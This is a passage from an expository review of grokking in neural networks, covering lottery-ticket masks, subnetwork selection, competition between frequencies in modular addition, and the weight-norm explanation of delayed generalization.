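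The network had a single hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons and about 42,000 parameters to fit only 1,000 training strings. Merrill and colleagues trained it with gradient descent and weight decay, using five random seeds. It fit the training strings early, but its accuracy on new strings stayed near chance for a long time before jumping to 100%.

To find which neurons mattered, they ranked the neurons by the size of their incoming weights and removed the lowest-ranked ones. The active subnetwork is the smallest set of top-ranked neurons that gives the same prediction as the full network on every input in a chosen set. This measure needs no test labels because it compares the subnetwork's predictions with the full network's.

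The active subnetwork was large during memorization, then shrank by orders of magnitude just as the test loss fell. It ended with six neurons in three of the runs and eight in the other two. Merrill and colleagues saw the same pattern with a tenth of the weight decay, and with four hidden bits instead of three. *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025) reports a similar pattern on data from a simple physical model of magnetism. Many neurons became inactive between epochs 10,000 and 17,000, while the network was grokking, and a comparison network whose sparsity stayed constant did not grok.

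Merrill and colleagues also tracked, throughout training, the average norm of the neurons that ended up in the active subnetwork, of all the other neurons, and of a random group the same size as the subnetwork. The three averages were similar until shortly before test accuracy jumped. Then the norms of the subnetwork's neurons grew quickly while the norms of the rest decayed. Neurons that had been dominant during memorization grew slightly at first and then decayed.

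Some of this growth was inevitable, because the active subnetwork is defined as the neurons with the largest final weights. The timing is more informative. Six average neurons out of 1,000 hold about 0.6 percent of the squared norm. If they had a constant growth advantage, each would have twice the squared norm of a typical neuron after only 14 percent of the time the six need to reach half the total. Merrill and colleagues saw no such gap until near the end of the plateau, so the advantage seems to have appeared late. A neuron's size early in training therefore doesn't predict whether it will end up in the active subnetwork. Some other property might, such as how well its weights happen to line up with the three hidden bits.

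Large weights don't guarantee influence, so they also measured how often each group of neurons, acting alone, agreed with the full network on the test strings. After the transition, the small subnetwork reproduced the full network's predictions, and the remaining neurons agreed with them less often than before. This is good evidence that the small group now determined the network's predictions, but it doesn't show when that group became able to compute parity. During the plateau, the full network's accuracy on test strings is at chance, so even a subnetwork that computed parity perfectly would agree with it only about half the time. Comparing the subnetwork's predictions with the right answers would show whether it was already accurate before its weights grew.

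### Parity with eight, six or four neurons

The final sizes are interesting because there are simple ways to compute the parity of three bits with exactly eight or six neurons. Three bits have eight possible combinations, so a network can use one neuron for each. The neuron for (1, 1, −1), for example, computes

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − 2)

which is 1 for that combination and 0 for the other seven. The output layer then gives a positive weight to the four neurons whose combinations multiply to 1 and a negative weight to the other four.

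The six-neuron version keeps the four positive detectors and gives each an outgoing weight of 10. It replaces the four negative detectors with two broader neurons, each with an outgoing weight of −1. One of them computes ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 10x₃ − 9), which can be active only when x₃ is 1. It is active for (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1), where the answer is −1. It is also active for (−1, −1, 1), where the answer is 1, but it contributes only −3 while the detector contributes 10, so the output is still positive. The other broad neuron handles the cases where x₃ is −1 in the same way.

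Merrill and colleagues suggest that their networks learned some variant of these two constructions. They call this speculation, since they inferred it from the number of neurons and not from the weights. An even smaller solution exists, which uses only the sum X of the three bits:

1 + 2·ReLU(X − 1) − ReLU(X + 1) − ReLU(−X − 1)

This equals 1 when X is 3 or −1, and −1 when X is 1 or −3, so it always gives the right answer. It takes four neurons, one of which supplies the constant 1. None of the five runs produced it. If training does select among subnetworks, it doesn't reliably select the smallest one that works.

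Parity is also unusually well suited to this kind of result because it has such a small solution. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) conjectures that networks grok on parity because this small solution exists. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer for modular addition, by contrast, most of the middle-layer neurons were each tuned to a single frequency, so the generalizing solution occupied most of the layer. A subnetwork for modular addition may therefore need to be a set of individual weights spread across many neurons, which is how Minegishi and colleagues defined theirs.

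### Retraining from a grokked mask

Minegishi and colleagues worked mainly on addition modulo 67. Their dataset had 2,211 pairs, each in only one order, and they trained on 40 percent of them. Using one order prevents a network from getting a test pair right because the reversed pair was in the training set. Merrill and colleagues found that a transformer trained on addition did get some test pairs right before it grokked, and that their share matched the share of test pairs with a reversed copy in the training set. On division, where order matters, test accuracy before grokking was close to zero.

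The network converts each of its two input numbers into a list of 500 values, adds the lists, and passes the sum through 48 ReLU neurons. Minegishi and colleagues applied Frankle and Carbin's procedure to this network, taking the mask after it had generalized. By default they removed 60 percent of the weights.

In these grokked tickets, test accuracy rose almost together with training accuracy. In the full network, test accuracy rose most steeply between epochs 16,000 and 20,000. Grokked tickets also generalized sooner than full networks in a one-layer transformer and on several other tasks, including other modular operations, polynomial regression, sparse parity and handwritten digit recognition.

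The effect depended on how many weights were pruned. The ratio of generalization time to memorization time was lowest with 70 percent of the weights removed. Removing 30 percent helped less, and with 90 percent removed the network could no longer generalize. Heavier pruning also slowed memorization, which by itself lowers the ratio, but generalization time fell too in every setup tested.

This result matches the trainable version of the selection hypothesis, which predicts that the subnetwork learns with little delay when it trains alone from its original weights. The result does not support the pre-existing version, because the tickets' test accuracy rose during training instead of starting high.

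The effect of mask timing is more direct evidence against the pre-existing version. Minegishi and colleagues took masks every 2,000 epochs and retrained each resulting subnetwork. Subnetworks from masks taken before about epoch 25,000 never fully generalized, and their accuracy corresponded to the full network's test accuracy when the mask was taken. If a good subnetwork existed from the start and training steadily amplified it, its weights should stand out well before the full network generalizes, and an early mask should capture it.

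However, magnitude pruning can only detect a subnetwork whose weights are already large. In Merrill and colleagues' experiment, the winning neurons had the same average norm as random neurons for most of the plateau, so an early mask based on size would have missed them even if they had been useful all along. The failure of early masks is therefore evidence against steady amplification from initialization, but it does not rule out an early subnetwork that was good but had small weights.

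### Controls for norm and sparsity

A grokked ticket has fewer weights than the full network, a smaller weight norm, and a particular pattern of remaining weights. Minegishi and colleagues tested the norm and the number of weights separately. Neither explained the result, so they credited the pattern.

They shrank all the weights of a full network by the same factor until its starting norm matched the ticket's. They did this once for the usual norm (L2) and once for the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values. In our earlier example, the starting weights were (0.5, −1, 0.2) and the ticket kept (0, −1, 0.2). The L2 norm falls from 1.136 to 1.020, so the L2-matched network starts at 0.898 times the original weights, or (0.449, −0.898, 0.180). The L1 norm falls from 1.7 to 1.2, so the L1-matched network starts at (0.353, −0.706, 0.141).

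In both the main network and the transformer, both matched networks took much longer to generalize than the ticket. A small starting norm therefore isn't enough to remove the delay. But Minegishi and colleagues matched the norms only at the start and let them change freely afterward. The L2 norm fell as test accuracy rose, and all the networks ended at similar values. We would also expect this if networks generalized only once the norm reached a certain level and the ticket got there sooner. Ruling that out requires controlling the norm throughout training, as Truong and colleagues did with their norm clamp.

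The ticket did end with a lower L1 norm. Minegishi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the weights of the good subnetwork had become stronger. For a given L2 norm, the L1 norm is lower when a few weights are much larger than the rest. For example, the weights (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have an L2 norm of 5, but their L1 norms are 7 and 5. Holding 60 percent of a network's weights at zero already concentrates the norm in the remaining weights, so much of the difference could come from the mask itself.

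They tested sparsity with masks that removed just as many weights but came from the untrained network. One mask was random. The others came from three established methods, which give each weight a score and remove the weights with the lowest scores:

- SNIP scores a weight by multiplying its value by the gradient of the loss, which estimates how much removing it would change the loss.
- GraSP also takes into account how removing the weight would change the gradients of the other weights.
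- SynFlow uses no data and scores a weight by how much it contributes to the total strength of all paths through the network.

All of these subnetworks did worse than the full network, and some of the scoring methods did worse than random pruning. So removing weights does not by itself speed up generalization, and removing the wrong ones slows it down.

These comparisons are useful, but they don't separate the effect of which weights a mask keeps from the effect of how many it keeps in each layer. Arora and Teuscher found that, on image tasks, methods that prune before training seem to determine how many weights each layer keeps more than which ones. A grokked mask may also have an unusual distribution of weights across layers. Shuffling the mask within each layer would preserve the number of weights kept there but destroy the pattern. If the shuffled ticket lost its advantage, that would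 be much stronger evidence that the pattern matters.

Minegishi and colleagues conclude that good structure must be the cause because the norm and sparsity are not. This doesn't follow, since "structure" here covers every difference they didn't control for. It could mean the number of weights in each layer, the pattern of connections, or a fit between that pattern and the starting weights. The trainable version of the hypothesis depends on this fit. Frankle and Carbin tested for such a fit by combining their masks with new random weights, but Minegishi and colleagues report no such test, so we don't know whether a grokked ticket needs its original starting weights.

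### The solution stored in the mask

The original weights may matter less here than in an ordinary lottery ticket, because the mask itself preserves each neuron's frequency. In a network that has grokked modular addition, each neuron's input weights rise and fall like a wave across the 67 numbers. Magnitude pruning keeps the weights near the peaks and troughs and removes the ones near zero, which leaves evenly spaced bands in the mask. The spacing of the bands gives the neuron's frequency. Minegishi and colleagues' pictures of the masks show periodic patterns of this kind, while the random, SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow masks have none.

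Resetting the weights does not erase everything the network has learned, because the connections that the mask keeps still hold part of the solution. The mask keeps or removes each of roughly 100,000 weights, so it has ample room to record which neurons should use which frequencies. This would also explain why early masks are only about as good as the network they came from, since a mask taken before the network has formed the waves cannot record them.

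Minegishi and colleagues measured how strongly each neuron's weights concentrate on a few frequencies, using a quantity they call Fourier entropy. The ticket's weights were clearly periodic by epoch 2,000, when the full network's weights still looked random. The full network's weights were periodic by epoch 30,000. A structure with the right periods is therefore enough to remove most of the delay. The retraining experiment can't determine whether the full network spent the delay searching for that structure among its subnetworks or gradually building it.

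They also looked for a more general description of good structure by treating the network as a graph, with neurons as points and weights as links. As the full network generalized, the average path between two points became longer and then settled, and neighboring points became less tightly clustered. But when they found a generalizing subnetwork by pruning alone, the average path length fell slightly, from 1.964 to 1.959, while test accuracy rose from 68 to 92 percent, so path length doesn't seem to be a reliable sign of a good subnetwork. The periodic weights seem a more convincing sign, because they match the mechanism Nanda and colleagues worked out.

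### Whether the mask changes before the network generalizes

If training searches for a good subnetwork, the mask should change when the network finds one. Minegishi and colleagues computed a mask every 2,000 epochs and measured the Jaccard distance between each mask and the next. This distance is the fraction of the weights kept by at least one of the two masks that are kept by only one. It is 0 for identical masks and 1 for masks with no weights in common. If two masks each keep 40 weights and share 30, they keep 50 different weights in total, and 20 of those are in only one mask, so the distance is 20/50, or 0.4.

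The masks changed fastest between epochs 16,000 and 20,000, when test accuracy also changed fastest. The two changes also coincided on polynomial regression and sparse parity. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that structural changes drive generalization, but measurements 2,000 epochs apart can't show which change came first. The mask depends only on the ranking of the weights by size, so it could also change as a side effect when weights used for memorization decay, whatever causes the decay.

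In some networks, the most visible change in structure comes after generalization. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) tracked the effective rank of a network's first layer, which is roughly the number of independent directions its weights use. The networks were trained on modular addition and modular multiplication, and all 15 runs per task grokked. On one task, test accuracy passed 95 percent at about step 12,600, and the effective rank began to fall at about step 18,900. On the other, the corresponding steps were about 15,600 and 22,300. A simpler weight structure therefore can't have caused the jump in accuracy in those networks, at least by this measure.

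*MINAR* (2026) found a similar order of events in a network trained to run the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds shortest paths in a graph. The full network generalized almost immediately, while the weights that formed its final circuit generalized later. A generalizing circuit was already present at epoch 1,000, but it was much larger, and a penalty on the size of the weights trimmed it during the rest of training. Because this network generalized without a delay, it isn't a counterexample to selection in grokking. It does show that a small subnetwork in a finished model can be the remains of a larger solution rather than what made the model generalize.

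### Pruning a memorizing network

In their other test, Minegishi and colleagues froze the weights of a network that had memorized its training pairs and used edge-popup to search for a mask that lowered the training loss. They compared this with ordinary weight-decay training from the same starting point and with a combination of the two methods.

| Epoch | Weight decay, weights trained | Edge-popup, weights frozen | Both together |
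|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 53% | 68% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 80% | 96% |
| 1,400 | 100% | 84% | 99% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 92% | 100% |

The figures are average test accuracies. Pruning alone raised accuracy to 92 percent, so the memorizing network contained a subnetwork that got most of the unseen pairs right. Pruning was ahead of weight decay at epoch 600, but the lead may be due to chance because results at that point varied widely between runs (by 19 percentage points for edge-popup and 31 for weight decay). By epoch 1,000, weight decay was ahead. Combining the two gave the highest accuracy early on but ended no better than weight decay alone.

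This result comes closest to the idea that a network already contains a good subnetwork before it generalizes. But edge-popup is itself a form of training, and the choice of mask can store a solution just as the weights can. Ramanujan and colleagues found that edge-popup works even on random weights. A run of edge-popup on this same network before any training is still needed for comparison. If it also reached 92 percent, memorization would have contributed nothing to the subnetwork. A much lower score would mean that a generalizing subnetwork had started to form while the full network was still failing on the test pairs, as the competition version predicts.

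Even with that comparison, the experiment would not show how ordinary training moves from memorization to generalization. Weight decay reached 100 percent by changing the weights, and these results don't indicate that it ended up with the subnetwork that edge-popup found. Comparing the two masks would be a simple way to check.

### Good structure without a mask

Later work confirmed that supplying the right structure can shorten the delay, but found that the structure doesn't need to be a mask. Hidajat, Stoll and An (2026), in *Grokking as Structural Inference*, repeated the ticket procedure with a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. They compared the resulting lottery ticket with a network that started from new random weights, kept all of them, and had an extra penalty that pushed its attention toward the positions of the two numbers. The penalized network generalized at least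 as fast as the ticket across several random initializations.

They argue that a transformer's later layers memorize the training pairs so quickly that the loss almost vanishes, leaving too little gradient to correct the attention layer. Part of a ticket's benefit in transformers may therefore come from directing attention to the right places. That can't be the only benefit, because Minegishi and colleagues' main network has no attention layer and still learned much faster with a grokked mask.

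Another method, described in *Let Me Grok for You* (2025), trains a smaller network until it reaches 70 percent test accuracy and then copies its input layer into a larger one. The paper's tests include the same parity task that Merrill and colleagues used. However, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, found only a modest benefit on a harder task. The median time to generalize was 42,800 steps, excluding the smaller network's training, compared with 59,250 for ordinary training on the same three seeds.

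The biggest weakness of grokked tickets is that their structure comes from a network that has already solved the problem. In their own experiment, Jeong and colleagues addressed this by deriving the structure from the task before any training. Their main task uses the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and must name the single one that has the same effect as doing both. They trained on 40 percent of the 14,400 possible pairs. Across 20 seeds, the median network memorized by step 390 and generalized at step 64,050.

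The network receives each rearrangement as an unrelated symbol, so its input weights lie in a 120-dimensional space. Jeong and colleagues used the symmetry of the task to calculate a 16-dimensional subspace that contains everything the network needs. On modular addition, the same calculation gives the cosine and sine of a single frequency. They then restricted the network's input and output weights to the 16-dimensional subspace and trained it as usual. The median time to generalize fell from 64,050 steps to 150, and the network got 95 percent of the test pairs right before it had finished fitting the training pairs.

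They also had a good control for size. Restricting the network to a random 16-dimensional subspace was no use as a comparison, because the network couldn't even fit its training data. So they tried a gentler method, tilting the starting weights toward a subspace without changing their norm and then training them without restriction. The further they tilted the weights toward the calculated subspace, the shorter the delay became, while tilting them just as far toward random subspaces made no difference.

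Jeong and colleagues' results agree with those of Minegishi and colleagues on the role of weight decay. Minegishi and colleagues found that a grokked ticket with 81 percent of its weights removed, a rate found by careful tuning, generalized without weight decay. They concluded that weight decay helps a network find good structure but isn't needed afterward. Jeong and colleagues' restricted network also generalized without weight decay, at step 200 on all five seeds, while the unrestricted network stayed at chance for 100,000 steps.

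This strengthens the case that the right structure removes the delay, but it weakens the comparison with a lottery. The calculated subspace depends only on the task and worked for every random seed tested, so no network needed lucky starting weights. At initialization, about 13 percent of the squared norm of the input weights lay in the subspace, the share expected by chance for 16 dimensions out of 120. By the end of ordinary training, the median share was 90 percent. Training rotates the weights into the subspace rather than keeping some weights and discarding others.

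The outcome does resemble competition in one respect, because a deliberate head start can decide which of two subspaces wins. The calculation rates the two as equally good, yet ordinary training ended in the same one in all 20 runs, regardless of which happened to start with the larger share. When Jeong and colleagues raised the other subspace's starting share from 13 to 15 percent, it won in three of ten runs, and at 18 percent it won in all five.

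They also rotated the input weights in the middle of training, at step 5,000, when the networks had memorized but not generalized. The rotation put 70 percent of the squared norm in the calculated subspace, and the networks then generalized 2.4 times sooner than without it. After an equally large rotation toward a random subspace, they generalized only 1.1 times sooner. This is stronger evidence of cause than the timing of mask changes, because the rotation changes the structure directly without changing the norm.

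However, the same degree of alignment helped far more at the start of training than after memorization. According to the curve that Jeong and colleagues fitted to their runs, a network that begins with 70 percent of the squared norm in the subspace should generalize in about 800 steps. A network rotated to the same point after memorization still needed roughly 27,000. The position of the input weights therefore cannot explain most of the remaining delay. The most likely source is the rest of the network, which had already adapted to the memorized solution.

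## Competition between frequencies in modular addition

In the studies discussed so far, researchers took a good structure from a trained network or from the task and measured how much it shortened the delay before generalization. In modular addition, researchers can also start from the random initial weights and work out what training will do to them. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang, Chen and Yang derived equations for a small network and proved that, under certain assumptions, a neuron's initial weights determine which frequency it learns. No other result comes as close to a mathematical derivation of selection, although training here selects a frequency within each neuron rather than a subnetwork.

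### The race inside one neuron

Their network has a single layer of 512 hidden neurons and learns addition modulo 23. Each neuron has 23 input weights, one for each number, and 23 output weights, one for each possible answer. Given the pair (x, y), a neuron adds its input weights for x and y, applies a nonlinear function to the sum, and multiplies the result by its output weights to get 23 scores. The network adds up the scores from all the neurons and picks the answer with the highest total.

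Any list of 23 numbers is the sum of a constant and 11 waves, with frequencies from 1 to 11. A neuron's random starting weights therefore contain all 11 frequencies. Each wave has a magnitude (its height) and a phase (how far it is shifted sideways). For one frequency in one neuron, let α and φ be the magnitude and phase in the input weights, and β and ψ the magnitude and phase in the output weights. After training, almost all of each neuron's weight is in a single frequency, and ψ equals 2φ.

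The doubling of φ comes from the nonlinear function. He and colleagues used ReLU in most of their experiments and squaring in most of their theory. Squaring cos(wx + φ) + cos(wy + φ) produces a term proportional to cos(w(x + y) + 2φ), and an output wave with phase 2φ turns that term into a high score for the answer x + y. The misalignment D = 2φ − ψ therefore measures how well the neuron's two layers match at that frequency. They favor the right answer most strongly when D is 0° and count against it when D is 180°. Squaring seems a fair substitute for ReLU, because replacing ReLU with squaring in a trained network left accuracy at 100 percent, while replacing it with x³ reduced accuracy to about chance.

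Two things simplify the early stage of training, when the weights are tiny. The network gives all 23 answers nearly equal probability, so the gradient for one neuron barely depends on the others. And over the complete addition table, products of waves with different frequencies add up to zero, so the frequencies within a neuron don't affect each other either. Each one follows its own equations:

dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D

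dβ/dt = pα² cos D

dD/dt = −p(4β + α²/β) sin D

(The paper's main text has a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its appendix derives a plus sign.) The magnitudes grow when the misalignment is below 90° and shrink when it is above. The misalignment always moves toward zero, and it moves faster when the magnitudes are larger. The proportional growth rate of α is 2pβ cos D, which rises as β rises, so an aligned frequency grows faster than exponentially.

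### Two frequencies with numbers

Suppose two frequencies in the same neuron, A and B, both start with a magnitude of 0.02 in each layer. A starts misaligned by 30° and B by 120°. A's output magnitude initially grows at 23 × 0.02² × cos 30°, or about 0.008 per unit of time. B's initially shrinks at about 0.005 per unit of time, because cos 120° is negative. Solving the equations gives the following values.

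| Time | Misalignment of A | Output magnitude of A | Misalignment of B | Output magnitude of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30° | 0.020 | 120° | 0.020 |
| 0.25 | 16° | 0.023 | 90° | 0.019 |
| 0.5 | 8° | 0.027 | 59° | 0.020 |
| 1.0 | 1° | 0.058 | 17° | 0.026 |
| 1.25 | 0° | 0.166 | 7° | 0.033 |
| 1.33 | 0° | 0.42 | 5° | 0.036 |

B shrinks at first, then returns to its original size after half a unit of time. By time 1.33, A has grown 21-fold and B hasn't yet doubled. According to the equations, A becomes infinite at about 1.38 and B at about 1.96. Real weights stay finite because the equations stop applying once the weights are large enough for the network to score some answers higher than others.

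B follows exactly the path it would follow without A, and it loses because A reaches the explosive stage first. This is a race, not the displacement that the competition version of the selection hypothesis describes.

### The theorem and the role of magnitude

The main theorem on this race makes three assumptions:

- The neurons use squaring.
- Training uses all p² pairs, with infinitely small steps and no weight decay.
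- Every frequency starts with the same small magnitude κ in both layers, and the phases are random and independent.

Under these conditions, the frequency with the smallest initial misalignment wins in any given neuron, with a probability of at least 1 − p^(−c) up to logarithmic factors, where c is a positive constant. Winning means that every other frequency's output magnitude falls below a chosen fraction ε of the winner's. Leaving out a smaller term, the time this takes is at most of the order of

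[(c + 1) log p + log(1/(1 − ε))] / (pκ)

Halving the starting weights therefore roughly doubles the time. The core of the proof is that if one frequency starts with less misalignment than another, its output magnitude is at least as large at every later time.

Real networks start with unequal magnitudes, and the equations imply that this matters a great deal. Doubling a frequency's starting magnitudes halves the time it needs to reach the explosive stage, whereas a moderate improvement in alignment saves very little. A frequency that starts with a misalignment of 120° and magnitudes 1.5 times as large would reach that stage slightly before a perfectly aligned one. Differences in alignment alone also tend to leave the two leading frequencies close in size. Among 11 frequencies with random misalignments, the smallest misalignment averages 15° and the second smallest 30°. With those values and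 equal starting magnitudes, the second frequency would have grown about 15-fold by the time the first had grown 20-fold, and the first would have to grow nearly 500-fold to lead by a factor of ten. The starting weights would have to be extremely small for the equations to remain valid that long.

In simulations, He and colleagues found that the frequencies that grow largest start with both a large magnitude and a small misalignment. The theorem proves only the claim about misalignment, so the evidence for the claim about magnitude comes from the simulations.

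Independent work supports the claim that the winning frequency is predictable. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, ran a simplified set of equations alongside real training, starting both from the same random weights. About half of the 50 neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted it correctly for 93 percent of these. The task was addition modulo 7, which has only three frequencies, so guessing would have been right about a third of the time and a larger modulus would be a harder test.

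### How many noisy neurons give one answer

A neuron that has settled on one frequency still can't add reliably. With squaring and aligned phases, its score for answer j is proportional to

cos²(w(x − y)/2) × [cos(w(x + y − j)) + 2cos(wj + 2φ) + cos(w(x + y + j) + 4φ)]

The first term in the brackets is largest when j is the right answer. The other two are noise that depends on the neuron's phase. If many neurons share a frequency and their phases are spread evenly, the noise cancels and the first term adds up. He and colleagues call this majority voting. When every frequency has the same number of neurons and all neurons have equal strength, the total score for j is proportional to a sum that starts at −1 and gains p/2 if j is the right answer, p/4 if j equals 2x modulo p, and another p/4 if j equals 2y modulo p.

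In an example from He and colleagues, x is 3, y is 7 and p is 23. The right answer, 10, scores 10.5. The wrong answers 6 and 14 score 4.75 each, and the rest score −1. The two false peaks come from the factor in front of the brackets, which doesn't depend on the phase and so can't cancel. They do little harm because the network exponentiates the scores to get probabilities, so the right answer's probability approaches 1 as the weights grow.

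Random initialization provides roughly the balance required for the vote. The frequencies compete separately within each neuron, so each of the 11 frequencies should win in about 47 of the 512 neurons, with phases scattered around the circle. In the trained network, all 11 frequencies were present and the neurons had similar magnitudes.

To see how much this variety matters, He and colleagues constructed solutions with 128 neurons of fixed strength. A single winning frequency did not solve the task. The loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.03 with four, and about 10^−14 with all 11. Restricting the phases to a fifth of the circle gave a loss of 4.82, which is worse than the 3.14 from giving every answer equal probability.

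### Survival in a shared embedding

Ding and colleagues studied an earlier and looser form of the same idea in a network where all the neurons share one embedding, the table that converts each number into a list of values. They used 128 values per number and trained the network on addition modulo 59, which has 29 possible frequencies. All 29 were present at the start, but only three to five remained after training. More remained when the embedding had more values per number.

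They measured a frequency's initial signal, which is the squared size of its component in the embedding. They then trained each of ten embeddings 50 times, with different random later layers and data splits each time. The correlation between a frequency's initial signal and how often it survived was 0.85. They also changed the signal by hand, which gives better evidence of cause. Frequencies whose signal they raised well above the average nearly always survived, and those whose signal they lowered well below it rarely did.

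Frequencies whose signal shrank least in the first four steps were also more likely to survive. The equations for a single neuron suggest that this is because early growth depends on alignment with the later layers as well as magnitude, and the embedding alone doesn't show that alignment. A simple classifier using both signal and early growth separated survivors from the rest with 83.8 percent accuracy. But if three to five of the 29 frequencies survive, always predicting death would be 83 to 90 percent accurate, so the classifier may be no better than that unless the two groups were balanced.

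Ding and colleagues also tried to describe the whole process with equations from ecology. The Lotka–Volterra equations give the growth of a predator or prey population as a term for its own size plus a term for the product of the two populations. A version for 29 frequencies fit the measured growth rates almost perfectly, but when they ran it forward from the start, the errors built up and the solution became unstable. A simpler equation worked better:

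dxᵢ/dt = aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … + aᵢ₂₉x₂₉ + bᵢ

Here xᵢ is the signal of frequency i, and the coefficients show whether a rise in one signal goes with a rise or a fall in another. The equation followed the signals well even when most of the coefficients were zero. This is weaker evidence of competition than it sounds, because each frequency has 30 adjustable numbers to fit a smooth curve over the first 1,000 steps, and a good fit doesn't show that one frequency causes another to decline. The equation also had to omit the terms that make the ecological equations a model of interacting species.

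Their most direct test of selection removed frequencies before training. When they kept only the two that had ended up strongest in a normal run, the network learned the task with those two alone, and faster than usual. When they kept two at random, the network had trouble learning, and other frequencies returned until there were at least three. When they kept only the strongest one, others also returned, for a total of four. The successful pair resembles a winning ticket made of frequencies instead of weights. However, as with grokked tickets, the pair was chosen using a network that had already been trained.

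### Frequencies as the unit of selection

These results fit the trainable version of the selection hypothesis well, because frequencies with small misalignments are well placed to learn and training makes them grow. The results may also support the pre-existing version. If everything except the best-aligned frequency in each neuron were deleted from the untrained 512-neuron network, it should be right on almost every pair. The right answer should lead the strongest wrong answer by about four times the typical noise, according to a rough estimate from the formula for a neuron's score that assumes squaring and equal starting magnitudes. Keeping a random frequency in each neuron instead would leave the network at chance, because the misalignments would cancel on average.

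If that estimate is right, the good solution is present from the start, hidden by the other ten frequencies in each neuron. Unlike the existence proofs for subnetworks, the theorem also explains why training would favor this solution. The good solution combines the frequencies with the smallest misalignment in each neuron, and gradient descent selects those frequencies under the theorem's assumptions.

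But the combination isn't a subnetwork in the usual sense, because every competing wave uses all 46 of a neuron's weights. Setting some of the weights to zero would blend frequencies instead of isolating one, so a mask over weights can only approximate the choice between them. The norm-share equation still applies, because a neuron's squared norm is the sum of the contributions from its constant part and its frequencies. All 512 neurons also stay in use, whereas on the parity task a small group takes over.

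The frequencies must also grow much stronger before they are useful in the full network, and their phases must rotate to the right values. Training therefore changes the weights within each winning frequency as well as which frequency dominates.

The task determines the candidates. Wang and colleagues derived the waves from statistics of the addition table, without assuming that waves would matter. For XOR, the same calculation predicted a different set of patterns, which appeared in the trained weights. Initialization then determines which candidates win, at least for modular addition. That may not hold elsewhere, since ordinary training ended in the same subspace in every run of Jeong and colleagues' main experiment.

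Strong selection can make training unstable. With squaring, a few neurons with well-aligned phases grow so fast that they dominate the output before the others have developed. He and colleagues note that normalizing the gradient, or restricting gradient descent to a sphere, can reduce the problem. Keeping a few neurons from growing far ahead of the rest helps here because the solution needs many neurons.

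### Whether the race explains the delay

The theorem can't explain grokking by itself, because it assumes training on the complete addition table, which leaves no unseen pairs to generalize to. He et al. studied grokking in a separate experiment, training on 75 percent of the pairs with weight decay, and divided the run into three stages.

1. In the first 2,200 steps or so, the loss gradient dominates and the network memorizes the training pairs. Test accuracy reaches about 70 percent, but only because the network treats (x, y) and (y, x) identically. It gets every pair wrong if neither order was in the training set.
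2. From then until about step 10,000, the gradient and weight decay are both important. The weights keep growing overall, while the weaker frequencies in each neuron fade. Test accuracy climbs to about 95 percent.
3. After that, the gradient is close to zero and weight decay dominates. The weights shrink, and accuracy creeps toward 100 percent.

Most of the competition happens in the first stage. By step 2,200, each neuron already had a visible dominant frequency, but also a lot of activity at other frequencies. This activity arises because pairs are missing from the addition table, so waves of different frequencies no longer cancel exactly. The rest of the delay is the time it takes to remove this activity. He et al. say that weight decay prunes it, which requires the gradient to keep rebuilding the dominant frequency but not the others.

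The length of the second stage fits this account. At these settings, weight decay removes 0.02 percent of every weight per step, so a component that receives no gradient loses half its size in about 3,500 steps. Over the 7,800 steps of the second stage, it would fall to about a fifth of its size. The delay is therefore about as long as weight decay takes to remove the leftover components, and much longer than the competition between frequencies.

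Other experiments also separate the selection of frequencies from generalization. In Ding and colleagues' network, the gradient on the embedding peaked at around step 100 and was negligible after step 1,000, when weight decay became the main influence on it. Without weight decay, all the frequencies survived and the network didn't generalize. Wang and colleagues found that a network without weight decay fit all its training data, including some deliberately wrong labels, but got none of the test pairs right. They describe weight decay as a survival threshold, since a neuron shrinks toward zero unless one of its frequencies grows fast enough to overcome the decay. In their network, the surviving neurons grew at the same time as accuracy improved, so slow competition between frequencies might add to the delay in generalization in some settings.

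Losing neurons during training doesn't seem to be essential. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 256 neurons in each hidden layer on addition modulo 31. They measured the effective number of neurons in the first layer, which is 256 if all have equally large outgoing weights and 1 if only one has nonzero outgoing weights. It was about 255 when the network had just fit its training data, and had fallen to between 150 and 170 by the time test accuracy reached 95 percent. On timing alone, this looks like a smaller subnetwork emerging during the delay and producing generalization.

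Sager and colleagues then rescaled the gradients so that they were the same size for every neuron in that layer. The network still grokked and used waves to add, but it ended with 254 effective neurons. Its test accuracy was 97.6 percent, compared with 99.8 percent for ordinary training. The network can therefore generalize without losing the neurons that normally drop out during the delay.

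## Weight norm as the rival explanation of grokking

The explanations so far depend on the network's neurons, masks, frequencies or subspaces. A simpler explanation uses only the weight norm, a single number for the whole network. A network that has memorized its training data may have weights that are too large for it to generalize, and the delay before it generalizes may be the time they take to shrink. If so, the changes in subnetworks could be a side effect of the falling norm.

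### The norm at which networks generalize

The idea comes from *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022), which compares the lowest training loss a network can reach at each weight norm with its test loss there. At very small norms, the network can't fit the training data. As the norm rises, the training loss drops to nearly zero and stays there, forming an L-shaped curve. The test loss forms a U, lowest at moderate norms and rising again at larger ones. A network that starts with large weights therefore fits its training data while its test loss is still high. Because the training loss is nearly flat at these norms, only weight decay moves the network toward the bottom of the U, and it does so slowly.

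This would explain why researchers could produce grokking outside arithmetic by scaling up the initial weights, and why weaker weight decay lengthens the delay. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that a network trained on 200 images of handwritten digits, with its starting weights multiplied by 100, generalized only because its weight norm fell. The paper adds that this isn't true of every case.

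Several studies found that networks generalize at a predictable norm. Kataria tracked the norm in 20 runs, 14 of which had a real delay between memorization and generalization. In all 14, the norm was lower at generalization than at memorization, and Kataria conjectures that networks generalize once the norm falls to 30 to 50 percent of its value at memorization. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that the typical weight size at generalization varied by only about 15 percent across five networks of the same width, even though some took much longer to generalize.

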